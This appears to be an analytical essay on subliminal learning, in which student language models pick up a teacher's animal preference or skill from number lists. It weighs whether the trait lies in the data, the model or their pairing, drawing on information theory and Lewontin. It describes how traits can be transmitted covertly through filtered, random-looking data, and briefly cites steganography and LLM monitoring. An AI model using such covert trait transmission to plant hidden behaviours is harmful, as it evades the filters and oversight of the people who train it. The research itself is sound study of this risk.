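All of these experiments begin with a teacher that has the trait. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They took 19,990 requests to continue a number list and generated the replies at random, with every number from 0 to 999 equally likely. Training Llama-3.2-1B on all these numbers left its preferences roughly unchanged. It named elephants as its favourite animal 17% of the time before training and about as often afterwards.

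They then looked for the numbers that were pushing the model towards or away from elephants. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on the $i$-th number, and let $q$ be the gradient of the loss on answering "elephant" to questions about favourite animals, minus the average gradient for 16 other animals. A training step on that number changes the weights by $-\eta g_i$. To first order, this changes the loss for "elephant", relative to the other animals, by

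$$-\eta\, q^\top g_i.$$

Training on the number makes "elephant" more likely if $q^\top g_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Long and Paulo calculated this score for every number in the replies, using the gradients of a Llama student that had already trained on the full dataset.

The researchers then trained a new student from the original Llama, masking the 27% of numbers that scored lowest. A masked number stays in the text, but the student isn't trained to predict it. This student named elephants 80% of the time. When they masked the highest-scoring 27% instead, the rate fell to nearly zero, and masking numbers at random made almost no difference.

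Some preferences were again much easier to produce than others. The method also raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%, but the rates for snakes, dragons and orangutans reached only 6–8%, and the rate for polar bears barely changed.

The effect came from many of the numbers, not just a few unusual ones. The researchers divided the elephant ranking into tenths and masked one tenth at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily, from 1% when they masked the most pro-elephant tenth to 50% when they masked the most anti-elephant one. Evidently some of the random numbers push the model toward elephants and others push it away, and the two effects roughly cancel out when none are masked.

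The numbers that work best differ between models, and even between versions of one model trained with the same recipe but different random seeds or data orders, so a number isn't pro-elephant in itself. The scores also depend on the stage of training. When Long and Paulo calculated them with Llama as released, masking the anti-elephant numbers raised the rate only to about 25–28%.

These results are about the strongest experimental support so far for the view that the trait is in the model. The original numbers were random, and no model that preferred elephants wrote the data. Long and Paulo call their work preliminary and say they are unsure why the method works.

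An obvious objection is that the masking adds information. The researchers chose the mask based on how each number would affect the answer "elephant", so the masked dataset is no longer random in the relevant sense. With about ten numbers in each reply, the choice of which 27% to mask could encode up to about 168,000 bits, far more than the just over four bits needed to name one of 17 animals. Someone who had the mask and the right model could calculate the scores and work out which animal the researchers had chosen. On this account, Long and Paulo supplied the information that a teacher model would otherwise have put into the data.

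This seems right, and it means the experiment can't show that the preference for elephants came from the model alone. But the experiment does show that the data need not come from a model that likes elephants. The scores that determined the mask also came from the model's own gradients, so the mask largely contains information about how that model reacts to particular numbers. If a random mask happened to be identical to the chosen one, training would have the same effect, even though nobody had selected it to produce the preference. The deliberate choice explains how the researchers found such an unlikely mask, but it isn't an additional cause acting on the student during training.

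### A skill the student did not have

A pretrained language model can easily have a liking for elephants, since its training text describes elephants and people who like them. A harder case for this view is a student model that acquires something its weights did not contain at all. Cloud's team reported such a case in their original work, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

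The network takes an image and produces ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9, plus three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The team trained a teacher on labelled digits using only the ten digit outputs. This also changed the extra outputs, because they depend on the same inner layers. A student that started from the same random weights as the teacher was then trained to match only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. Although it never saw a digit or a label during training, it classified over 50% of real digits correctly, where guessing would give about 10%.

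Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this with 100 random seeds and got an average of 55%, with students ranging from 26% to 76%. They also tested whether the effect described by the first-step theorem lasts through training by comparing the student's gradient at each step with the gradient that would improve its digit classification. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the alignment was positive on 78% of steps.

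This slight tendency caused the skill. Whenever the alignment was positive, the researchers removed the part of the student's update that pointed along the digit gradient. The student still matched the extra outputs equally well, but it classified only 10% of digits correctly. Two students can thus fit the same data about equally well and differ almost completely in the skill they acquire. That fits the view that the model trained on the data matters, although the researchers needed real digits to calculate what to remove.

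The student's untrained weights classified digits no better than guessing, so they held no digit skill for the noise images to bring out. The teacher had learned the skill from labelled images, and the only route from the teacher to the student was through the extra outputs. The student's starting weights were close to weights that classify digits, so one could say the skill was in the student as a potential. But they were presumably also close to weights that label every 3 as a 7, and a teacher trained on those labels would move the student toward those weights instead. If "in the model" covers everything a model could learn, the phrase can't be used to identify where a trait came from.

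Still, whether the student can learn from the extra outputs depends on its starting weights. Li and colleagues got 75% accuracy when their teacher and student shared starting weights and 10% when they did not. Brockers and colleagues changed the starting weights one part at a time to find out which parts have to match. Giving the student new random inner layers weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it, provided there were enough extra outputs. But students with a new random final layer for the digit outputs stayed at chance, however many extra outputs they trained on.

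That final layer turns the network's internal features into answers about digits, and the student never trains it. Training on noise can give the student internal features like the teacher's, but they don't lead to correct answers without a compatible final layer. The student has that layer from the start, but its inner layers can start out unrelated to the teacher's, so it is hard to argue that they already contained the skill.

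It isn't clear how far this result applies to a language model's preference for owls. To test whether something like a steering vector could explain the digit result, Blank and colleagues let training adjust only the constant terms added in each layer. Accuracy stayed near 10%, so the digit network seems to acquire its skill differently from how a language model acquires a preference.

Dubiński and colleagues looked for a new skill in a language model. They created a small random network with 420 weights that turns four input numbers into four outputs, and trained a Qwen teacher to predict those outputs. The base model had no way to predict this arbitrary function's outputs, and only 0.1% of its answers had the required format of four whole numbers. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to general instructions, and the team filtered out digits and task-related words.

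A student trained on this material explained 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to the real examples. No system prompt the team tried matched the student. A steering vector trained directly on the task did about as well as the student on ordinary inputs, at 39%, but explained only 11% on inputs outside the training range, where the student explained 29%. The student had learned more than this steering vector could provide, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training only brings out a tendency the model already has.

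However, at each position in the text, this student also received the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens. Another student, trained only on the words the teacher had written, learned to answer with four whole numbers but explained none of the variation in them. The digit students had a similar advantage, since they trained on exact output values instead of samples.

Ordinary text was enough to pass on a skill that Qwen already partly had. The base model correctly counted how often a letter occurs in a list of words 27% of the time. A student reached 60% after training on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, without access to the teacher's probabilities.

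## The view that the trait belongs to the pairing of data and model

On the pairing view, it is already true before training that this student will start naming owls if it trains on this file of numbers in this way. That is a fact about the student and the file together, and neither the file nor the untrained student contains a preference for owls.

Much of the evidence so far fits that description. The digit students, for example, needed both the outputs of a trained teacher and a final layer that matched the teacher's. But dependence alone is not enough to establish the pairing view, because a property can depend on a second thing and still belong to the first, as in Boyle's example of gold. The pairing view needs the stronger claim that the file's information about owls, or its share of the credit for the result, has no definite value until someone specifies a reader. Philosophers, computer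 scientists and a geneticist have argued for claims of this kind, mostly long before anyone trained one language model on another's numbers.

### What the receiver already knows

The philosopher Fred Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of his 1981 book, defines what it takes for a signal $r$ to carry the information that a source $s$ is in some condition $F$. Let $k$ be whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The signal carries the information if

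$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1,$$

so that the receiver becomes certain of something that $k$ left open.

In one of his examples, from chess, you learn that your opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If you already know that your opponent's pieces fill all but one of the other squares the knight could have moved to, you now know where it is. Someone without that knowledge learns only that the knight is not on the first square.

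Number lists work similarly. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, $k$ includes the base model's probabilities, and the lists are evidence of a prompt about owls only to someone who also has those probabilities.

The student's weights play a similar role, though "knowledge" is too strong a word for them. Training pushes the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. If the student is a fresh copy of the base model, it differs from the teacher only because of the owl prompt, so on average the push is exactly the effect of that prompt. With any other student, the push also includes every other difference between the two models, which may be much larger than the prompt's effect.

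Taken strictly, Dretske's definition would exclude every file of numbers, since samples can make an owl prompt overwhelmingly probable but never certain. He requires certainty partly because reliability falls along a chain. If two links are each 91% reliable, the chain can be less than 90% reliable. He answers the objection that nothing is ever certain by saying that only some alternatives are relevant. If the relevant alternatives are 17 animals, a large enough file comes very close to meeting his standard.

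Dretske holds that information exists in a signal whether or not anyone can extract it, and he does not conclude that it belongs to a pairing. He calls the reference to $k$ "a minor concession" to how people talk. Once $k$ is fixed, what the signal carries is objective. Someone who holds the data view could accept all of this and say that the owl preference is in the numbers, relative to knowledge of Qwen.

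Dretske's account also separates carrying information from having an effect. The thermometer in his room carries information about that room but not about another room that happens to be equally warm, because its reading doesn't depend on the other room. Suppose a random number generator produced, by chance, exactly the file that an owl-loving teacher would have written. A copy of the base model trained on that file would still acquire the preference, but the file would carry no information about an owl-loving teacher, because there was none. So Dretske's relativity concerns what someone can recover from the numbers, and a different argument is needed for how the numbers affect a student.

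### Information for a class of readers

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn the dependence on a receiver into a quantity. Let $Y$ be what someone wants to predict, such as the teacher's favourite animal, and let $X$ be the signal. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction methods available to the reader. Each method $f$ gives a probability distribution over the answers, written $f[x]$ when it uses the signal and $f[\varnothing]$ when it does not. The reader's remaining uncertainty with the signal is the lowest average loss that any available method achieves:

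$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right].$$

The uncertainty without the signal, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$, has $f[\varnothing]$ in place of $f[x]$. The usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

Suppose the teacher's favourite is equally likely to be any of 17 animals. Without the numbers, every reader has $\log_2 17 \approx 4.1$ bits of uncertainty. If a reader equipped with Qwen sees the numbers and gives the right animal a probability of 90%, dividing the rest evenly among the other 16, its remaining uncertainty is about 0.9 bits. The numbers therefore give it 3.2 bits of usable information. A reader that can only guess gets zero bits from the same numbers.

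Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. With unlimited computing power, anyone who has the public key can recover the original text from the encrypted version. So by Claude Shannon's standard measure, both versions contain the same information about, for example, the message's topic. But a program that classifies ordinary text can use the original and gets almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decryption therefore creates usable information, even though processing cannot add information by Shannon's measure.

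SALVE does something similar when it turns number lists that tell a person nothing into a prompt that anyone who reads English can use.

A defender of the data view can reply that, with Qwen held fixed, the prompt can't contain more Shannon information about the teacher's preferred animal than the lists do.

However, Shannon's measure is the special case in which $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function. Some of those functions have a complete copy of Qwen inside them. The measure is the same for everyone only because it gives everyone the decoder for free. It also describes a relation between many possible files and the teachers that might have written them, so it isn't a property that one file has in isolation. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, give a plainer case. A text in French can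 be full of information in Shannon's sense and have no usable information for readers who know only English. (They use the difference between two readers' usable information to define a steganographic gap.)

A description of which models can use the data has to specify the method as well as the weights. Whether Llama could use its teacher's numbers depended on how Hu's team searched or trained with it, so "usable by Llama" is incomplete.

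Usable information is also an average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that its value for a single signal can be negative, which means that the reader would have predicted better by ignoring that signal. For example, training on the elephant teacher's numbers made Qwen students name elephants less often, so someone who used the students' behaviour to infer their teacher's would be misled.

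### Records and jukeboxes

Even if usable information varies from reader to reader, some signals may work for nearly all of them. Douglas Hofstadter considered this possibility in "The Location of Meaning", a chapter of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a website has reposted as *When Is One Thing Not Always the Same?* He argues that meaning is part of an object to the extent that it "acts upon intelligence ...". He compares this to mass, which physicists treat as belonging to the object because, unlike weight, it doesn't change with the gravity around it.

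Hofstadter contrasts a record with the buttons on a jukebox. People say that the music is in the record and that the player only reveals it, but nobody says that a song is in the buttons A and 5, because the song was already in the machine. He gives four reasons for treating the record differently. The music does not seem to be hidden in the player, each part of the groove matches a part of the music, other records produce other music, and the record can be separated from the player. The last two reasons also apply to the jukebox, since other buttons play other songs and the code "A-5" is easy to separate from the machine, so only the first two distinguish the record from the buttons.

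By those two tests, the numbers look like jukebox buttons, which select a song already in the machine. The cat puns and the pirate's daily routine came from the base model, and nobody has matched particular numbers to particular parts of a preference. But students can also learn things their base model did not contain. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, students picked up random steering vectors that corresponded to no recognizable trait. Number lists therefore seem to carry the direction, as a record carries music, while the model supplies the liking for owls.

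Hofstadter allows that even a jukebox button code could have meaning of its own. If "A-5" started the same song in every jukebox, and jukeboxes occurred in nature as galaxies do, we would probably say that "A-5" meant that song. The owl numbers are far from meeting this condition, since they strongly affect copies of the teacher's base model but affect most other models weakly or not at all.

A signal might also contain enough information to show how to read it. Hofstadter imagines two metal plaques drifting through space. One has two dots, which could mean anything. The other has rows of 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34 dots. Its finder could work out that each row is the sum of the two before it, and so build the right decoder, or "jukebox", from the message alone. Whether a file of numbers could do the same for a language model depends partly on the file's size.

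### Four bits and a few billion

Picking one of 17 animals takes 4.1 bits of information, and picking one of the 55 in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* takes 5.8. A language model can hold far more. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports an experiment that trained models on random data, which they could only memorize, until the amount memorized stopped rising. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter (adjustable weight), or about 3.6 billion bits for a model with a billion parameters.

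Other estimates are lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites 2 bits per parameter for facts that appeared 1,000 times in training and 1 bit for facts that appeared 100 times. At 16 bits per weight, a common storage format, a billion-parameter model takes up 16 billion bits, but these measurements suggest that it can use only a fraction of that for memory. Even the lowest estimate gives the model a billion bits, about 240 million times what is needed to specify one of 17 animals.

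The number file falls in between. A number from 0 to 999 holds at most about 10 bits, so 10,000 lists of ten numbers hold at most about a million. That is plenty for naming an animal. It is thousands of times too small to contain a billion-parameter model, so the file can't be like the longer plaque and supply its own reader. (It might contain clues to which public model wrote it, and someone could then download that model. But in that case the reader comes from the download.)

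Four bits may also be too low a figure for what the numbers convey. Morgulis and Hewitt recovered a vector from number lists that had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the teacher's owl vector. If such vectors have 3,584 values, like the internal state of the Qwen model that Li and colleagues used, the chance that a random direction would come that close is roughly

$$(1 - 0.80^2)^{3584/2} \approx 2^{-2600}.$$

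By that estimate, the lists supplied roughly 2,600 bits about the direction. The true figure is probably lower, because steering vectors are more likely to point in some directions than others. It is still much more than the information needed to pick an item from a menu, which counts in favour of the data view, but much less than the information needed to specify a model.

These comparisons involve two different ideas of information. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that a source with only two possible messages sends at most one bit of Shannon information per message, however complicated the messages are. Each could be an encyclopedia, provided the receiver already has both. Kolmogorov complexity measures the content of the message itself. The complexity $K_U(s)$ of a string $s$ is the length of the shortest program that makes a computer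 $U$ print $s$ and stop.

This looks like a way to measure what is in the data without mentioning a reader, but the computer $U$ is itself a reader. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of computer matters. For any two universal computers, meaning machines that can run any program, there is a constant $c$ such that for every string $s$,

$$|K_{U_1}(s) - K_{U_2}(s)| < c.$$

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that lets one machine run code written for another. Any program for $U_1$ can run on $U_2$ with the interpreter placed in front of it. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) explains that the constant can therefore be thought of as the length of an interpreter.

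This is reassuring for long strings, because $c$ stays the same as the strings grow. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that $c$ can be arbitrarily large, which matters greatly for short strings.

A program of little more than four bits can produce a full record of how an owl-loving model behaves, if it runs on a computer with the base model and a menu of 17 preferences built in. On a computer without the base model, the program must also supply the model, which could take 3.6 billion bits. That extra length is nearly 900 million times the length of the four-bit program, though it would add less than half a percent to a program a trillion bits long. A count of the bits needed to specify a liking for owls is therefore useful only when the machine is specified too.

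The theorem applies to universal computers and strings. A student in training is not a universal computer, so the comparison to subliminal learning is an analogy, not a proof. Even if the analogy holds, the four bits still matter because they are the only difference between an owl file and a cat file.

### Why the credit has no shares

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, reprinted from 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argues that causal credit cannot be divided into shares when the causes interact. If two men each lay bricks for a wall, you can compare their contributions by counting each man's bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick. On his view, if the data and the model interact to produce the owl preference, one cannot say that the data contributed,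 for instance, 30% of it.

His target was the idea that one can divide a person's height or IQ into a part due to genes and a part due to environment. The same reasoning applies to teachers and students if their strengths multiply, and Tang and colleagues found that a product of this kind, with a correction for how close together the two stages were, closely fits transfer between stages of a model's pretraining. Here is an invented example, with transfer in percentage points:

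| | Weak student (1) | Strong student (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher (2) | 2 | 20 |
| Strong teacher (8) | 8 | 80 |

Going from the weak pair to the strong pair raises transfer by 78 points. Improving the teacher first adds 6 points, and then improving the student adds 72. Improving the student first adds 18, and then improving the teacher adds 60. The teacher's share of the gain is therefore 8% or 77%, depending on the order. Nothing in the experiment shows that the average of the two is the true share.

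Statisticians often avoid this problem by dividing up the variation across a population instead of a single result. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) accepts that one of two factors may account for more of the variation in a population even if neither deserves particular credit in a single case, but argues that the usual method, analysis of variance, is badly suited to measuring this.

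The table shows one reason. If all four pairs are equally common, teachers account for 28% of the variation, students for 53%, and their interaction for the rest. If 90% of the students are strong, the teachers' share rises to 75%, although no individual teacher or student has changed. Lewontin calls this kind of analysis local because its result depends on which cases are common. He recommends studying the norm of reaction, which is the table of outcomes for every combination.

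Experiments also show that how much the type of data matters depends on the model. Van der Weijden and colleagues had some teacher models write chess moves instead of numbers, starting from real openings. Transfer was weaker with chess than with numbers, and the drop was much larger for Qwen than for Gemma.

This argument has a gap. Lewontin grants that shares make sense when causes add up, and taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. In the invented table, the strong teacher multiplies transfer by 4 with either student, and the strong student multiplies it by 10 with either teacher, so on a logarithmic scale the teacher's share of the improvement is 38% in either order. Someone could reasonably say that teachers and students make separate contributions and that percentage points are the wrong unit.

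This reply works only if the product formula holds and no factor is zero, since zero has no logarithm. It also doesn't show how many of the 80 points came from the teacher. But it makes a product of teacher and student strengths weaker evidence for the pairing view than it first appears. A student that reversed a teacher's effect, like the two-weight student whose trait went to −1, would be better evidence, because no choice of scale turns a reversal into a sum.

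Even when a trait's causes can't be divided into shares for the data and the model, the trait need not belong to the pair. A wall has a definite location even if we can't say what fraction of it is due to the man who mixed the mortar. Similarly, the owl preference is in the student's weights after training. Lewontin's argument only rules out tracing that preference back to separate shares from the data and the model.

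### Which trait, and whether any

Causes can interact and still affect the outcome in different ways. The philosopher James Woodward uses the term causal specificity for the degree to which varying a cause gives fine control over its effect. A radio's tuning dial is a more specific cause of what you hear than its power switch, because the dial controls which station plays and the switch controls only whether you hear anything.

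Paul Griffiths and colleagues proposed measuring specificity in bits. Let an experimenter set a cause $C$ to various values, and see how much those settings reveal about the effect $E$:

$$I(\hat{C}; E) = \sum_{c} p(\hat{c}) \sum_{e} p(e \mid \hat{c}) \log_2 \frac{p(e \mid \hat{c})}{p(e)}.$$

The hat means that the experimenter sets the value instead of merely observing it.

A Qwen student could be trained on any of 17 files, each generated by a teacher that loves a different animal. If every file reliably made the student prefer its teacher's animal, the choice of file would have a specificity of 4.1 bits. Suppose instead that the owl file is fixed and the choice is between a Qwen student and an unrelated model that doesn't respond to it. The only outcomes are a preference for owls or no change, so the choice of model has a specificity of at most one bit. In this example, the data act like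 a dial that selects which trait is passed on, while the model acts like a switch that determines whether it is passed on at all.

Unlike the other arguments, the pairing view explains why the data view seems natural to someone comparing cat files with owl files, and the model view to someone comparing Qwen with Ministral. It also doesn't require dividing the trait into shares for the data and the model.

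But the base model also limits which traits the data can pass on, as well as whether it passes on any. Qwen students never came to prefer four of the 16 animals that Blank and colleagues tested, so the files for those four all had the same result. Even if each of the other 12 had worked perfectly, the specificity would have been 3.5 bits instead of 4.

The measure also depends on the range of settings. If someone built 17 students that each developed a preference for a different animal when trained on the owl file, the choice of student would have 4.1 bits of specificity and the file would look like the switch. Nobody has built such a set, but the two-weight example and Long and Paulo's work on random numbers both suggest that models can respond to the same data in different ways.

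Biologists and philosophers have had a very similar dispute about genes. Hofstadter describes the case for locating an organism's plan in its DNA, which is that later generations inherit changes to the DNA but not changes to the proteins. He also gives the opposing case, that DNA relies on complicated chemistry in the cell that it does not encode, and so could be called an intricate series of jukebox buttons.

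Susan Oyama argued in *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985) that the information for building an organism arises during development rather than existing in the genes beforehand. Griffiths and Russell Gray added an argument from symmetry. If you hold the environment fixed and vary the genes, the organism carries information about its genes, and if you do the reverse, it carries information about its environment in exactly the same sense.

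The symmetry also holds for subliminal learning. Feng and colleagues trained two students, one of them with LoRA, and anyone who knew the set-up could tell which one from how often each named cats. The students' behaviour carried information about the training method, just as a cat-loving student's behaviour carries information about its teacher.

Causal specificity is one reply to this symmetry, because two factors can both make a difference but give very different degrees of control. Another comes from the biologist John Maynard Smith, who held that genes carry information in a sense that temperature and nutrition do not, because natural selection shaped genes for their effects on the organism. His reply is hard to apply to the original number lists, because the filter selected them for their format and nobody chose them to make a student like owls. It applies better to Long and Paulo's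 masked numbers, which the researchers picked for their effect on the answer "elephant".

### English needs a reader too

A sceptic can object that the pairing view is trivial. The sentence "I love owls" has no effect on a person who knows no English. If needing a reader makes a trait belong to a pairing, then every message belongs to a pairing, and the owl numbers are not a special case.

The premise is correct. Hofstadter considers an extreme version, which he calls the jukebox theory of meaning: no message has any meaning of its own, because some machine always has to add information first. He replies that human brains respond to the same triggers in much the same way, and that this agreement justifies placing the meaning in the message. If each brain responded in its own way, we would not be inclined to place it there.

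Signals differ in how many kinds of reader can use them. Almost any language model can use an English sentence about owls, including models trained separately on different text. The preference data that Hu's team selected for sycophancy worked for several unrelated models, though not equally well. Qwen's owl numbers work best for copies of Qwen. A file containing only the number 4 is useful only to a reader who has the right list of animals.

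Numbers can look random and still be widely recognizable, so looking random isn't all that separates an owl teacher's list from English. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (2007), a set of course notes, mentions that the digits of π are statistically random. Yet anyone who knows some mathematics can recognize 3.14159, and a civilization that had never heard of us could calculate it. An owl teacher's list may look similar, but recognizing it takes one particular set of weights.

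The location of the trait depends on how many kinds of reader can use the signal, not on how many people can read it. Qwen's weights are public, so millions of people could set up a model that can read the signal. An RSA key is tiny compared with a language model, but only one person may have it.

This reply requires care about which models count as readers. Hofstadter worries that if we define intelligence as whatever gets the same meaning from a message as we do, the claim that the meaning is in the message becomes circular. Similarly, if we counted only models that learn to prefer owls from Qwen's numbers, every reader would get the same preference by definition. It would be fairer to count all models that can learn to continue number lists well, however they answer questions about animals.

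When the class of models is chosen independently, the pairing view could turn out to be false. Saying "the preference is in the data" is harmless shorthand for an English sentence, because nearly any reader can get the preference from it. For the owl numbers, the same statement omits which model is needed. That omission would matter less with each unrelated model that acquired the owl preference from Qwen's numbers.

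## Whether transfer needs a shared starting point

The data view and the model view differ on which models can acquire a preference for owls by training on a file of Qwen's numbers. If only copies of Qwen do, most of the preference seems to come from Qwen. If models with unrelated weights do too, they must be responding to something in the numbers.

In the original experiments, preferences did not reliably pass between different base models, which favoured the view that the trait is located in the model. The one exception Anthropic reported in a 2025 post was transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably occurred because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier model. The researchers concluded that the lists contain "model-specific patterns rather than generally meaningful content".

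Two models from different companies differ in many ways, including their training text, their number of layers and the random weights they started from. A failed transfer between them doesn't show which difference was responsible.

"Shared starting point" is also ambiguous, because pretraining and fine-tuning each have one. Two models can begin pretraining with the same random weights but begin fine-tuning with very different ones.

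### Changing one thing at a time

Tang and colleagues separated differences in starting weights from differences in data order using variants of Pythia-160M, a small open model with 160 million weights. Some variants had the same random starting weights as the original but were pretrained on the same text in a different order. Others differed in both respects. Three more supposedly had different random starting weights and the original text order.

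Those three models were mislabelled. Their first saved weights differ from the original's, as they should, but the weights saved one step later match the original's exactly, so something had apparently reset them. The team checked this using the embedding rows for tokens that never appear in the training text. Training shrinks these rows without changing their direction, and in the finished models they still pointed the same way as the rows saved after the reset.

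The team therefore pretrained two new models with different random starting weights and the original text order. They also repeated the original pretraining, in case new hardware or software affected the results. One rerun used the same starting weights, text order and software version as the original, but 8 processors instead of 32. Small numerical differences can build up over a long training run, and transfer between this rerun and the original was only about as strong as between models that had seen the text in different orders.

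Pythia models continue text and can't follow instructions, so the researchers adapted the owl experiment. They fine-tuned each teacher to complete 50 openings, such as "My favorite animal is the", with one animal. The teacher then continued number lists, and the researchers trained a student on 10,000 of them. They gave the student 50 new openings and measured the probability it assigned to the teacher's animal as the next word. They trained control students the same way on numbers from the teacher's base model.

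The team tried many training settings and expected some to fail, so an average could have hidden a few real successes. They counted *exceedances* instead. For one animal and one pair of base models, let $p_i$ be the animal's probability in the $i$-th student of a biased teacher, and let $c_j$ be its probability in the $j$-th control student. The number of exceedances is

$$E = \#\{\, i : p_i > \max_j c_j \,\}.$$

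A student counts only if it beats every control for that pair, including controls trained with other settings. To estimate how many exceedances chance would produce, the team shuffled which runs counted as controls and recalculated $E$ 20,000 times. Pythia pairs that differed in both random weights and text order produced 5,010 exceedances in about 27,000 runs, while 95% of the shuffles produced 586 or fewer.

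The team also tested OLMo models with about a billion weights, pretrained on three different collections of text. Gains in the table are in percentage points, relative to a control with the same settings.

| Base models of teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same random weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
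| Pythia, different random weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same random weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different random weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

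Every row is far above chance. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M have different numbers of layers, so they can't have shared any starting weights, and Pythia and OLMo have different designs. Transfer through numbers therefore doesn't require a shared starting point.

A shared starting point still makes a very large difference. The median gains overstate transfer between mismatched pairs, because they exclude the roughly four in five students that failed to beat the controls. But the median gain of 0.8 points for Pythia pairs that differ in both respects combines four animals, and transfer was much stronger for dogs than for the other three. For dogs alone, the median gain was 5.6 points, compared with 49.0 within the same model. The untrained models gave the four animals probabilities of about 0.1% to 1.2%, so a gain of less than a point can double the original probability.

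These small gains were also specific to the teacher's animal, so training on unfamiliar numbers had not simply made the students more likely to mention animals in general. Where transfer between different models was large enough to check, the probability of dogs rose by three or four points, and no other animal's rose by more than 0.1.

Starting from the same random weights helped transfer in Pythia, but sharing only the order of the training text did not. In OLMo, neither had a detectable effect on average, but using the same finished model did. Together with the result from the near-copy of Pythia, this suggests that transfer depends on how close the two models' finished weights are, and that a shared random start helps only if it keeps them close.

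The size of the advantage also depends on when training stops. In Pythia, same-model transfer usually peaked partway through training and then declined, whereas transfer between different models was still rising after 25,000 steps. The strongest cross-model results in Pythia often came from students whose long training had also made them worse at predicting ordinary text. OLMo students lost very little of this ability.

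Feng and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B students on the same million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen students named cats in 57–80% of their answers and the Llama students in a few percent. Before training, Llama never named cats in 1,000 answers. The small rise in Llama may not come from the teacher's love of cats, because the comparison was with untrained Llama and not with Llama trained on a neutral Qwen model's numbers.

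### Good teachers and good students

Tang and colleagues found that transfer between two models was often stronger in one direction than the other, so it can't depend only on how similar the models are. A rerun of Pythia-160M made with newer training software passed its preference for dogs strongly to the original and to another rerun, but acquired little from either. Among the OLMo models, the one pretrained on the C4 collection was a comparatively strong teacher for the other two, and the one pretrained on Dolma was a comparatively strong student. These roles partly depend on the animal, since the differences between directions were much smaller for cats, lions and pigs than for dogs.

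To study the roles of teacher and student separately, the team used copies of Pythia-160M saved at 13 stages of its pretraining and paired every copy as a teacher with every copy as a student. A teacher's numbers didn't always have the most effect on students made from the same copy. Numbers from teachers made from the 85,000-step copy had more effect on students made from later copies.

Let $M_{ts}$ be the transfer from teacher stage $t$ to student stage $s$. The team fitted the formula

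$$M_{ts} \approx a_t\, b_s + c\, e^{-|t-s|/L},$$

where $a_t$ is the strength of the teacher, $b_s$ is the responsiveness of the student, and the last term adds some transfer when the two stages are close together. The constants $c$ and $L$ set how large this bonus is and how quickly it fades. Across 13 such grids for Pythia models, the formula explained 95–98% of the variation, and 90–97% when the team tested it on pairs left out of the fitting. Without the last term it explained 85–97%, and a formula that added the two strengths instead of multiplying them explained 67–83%. The full formula also worked well for three of four OLMo models.

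This is good news for the data view in one respect. A batch of numbers has a strength, $a_t$, that applies to every student in the grid. Only the last term depends on the match between a particular teacher and student, and including it raises the variation explained by between 1 and 10 percentage points. (The product is still an interaction, so the formula doesn't divide the credit between teacher and student.)

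However, all the models in one grid are snapshots of the same pretraining run. Unlike unrelated models, they share their random starting weights and much of their later training. The formula therefore can't show that a batch of numbers would have the same relative strength for Llama as for Qwen. The table above suggests that the match matters far more when the models are not closely related.

### Signals that cross between model families

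The advantage of a shared base model disappeared when Tang's team trained students on a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of on a list of numbers. Each student continued ordinary text and learned to match the probabilities of a teacher model that preferred bears. The researchers removed passages that mentioned animals. Among Pythia models of the same size, students acquired the preference about as well from teachers made from other Pythia models as from teachers made from their own base model. In a wider test with several sizes and model families, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings.

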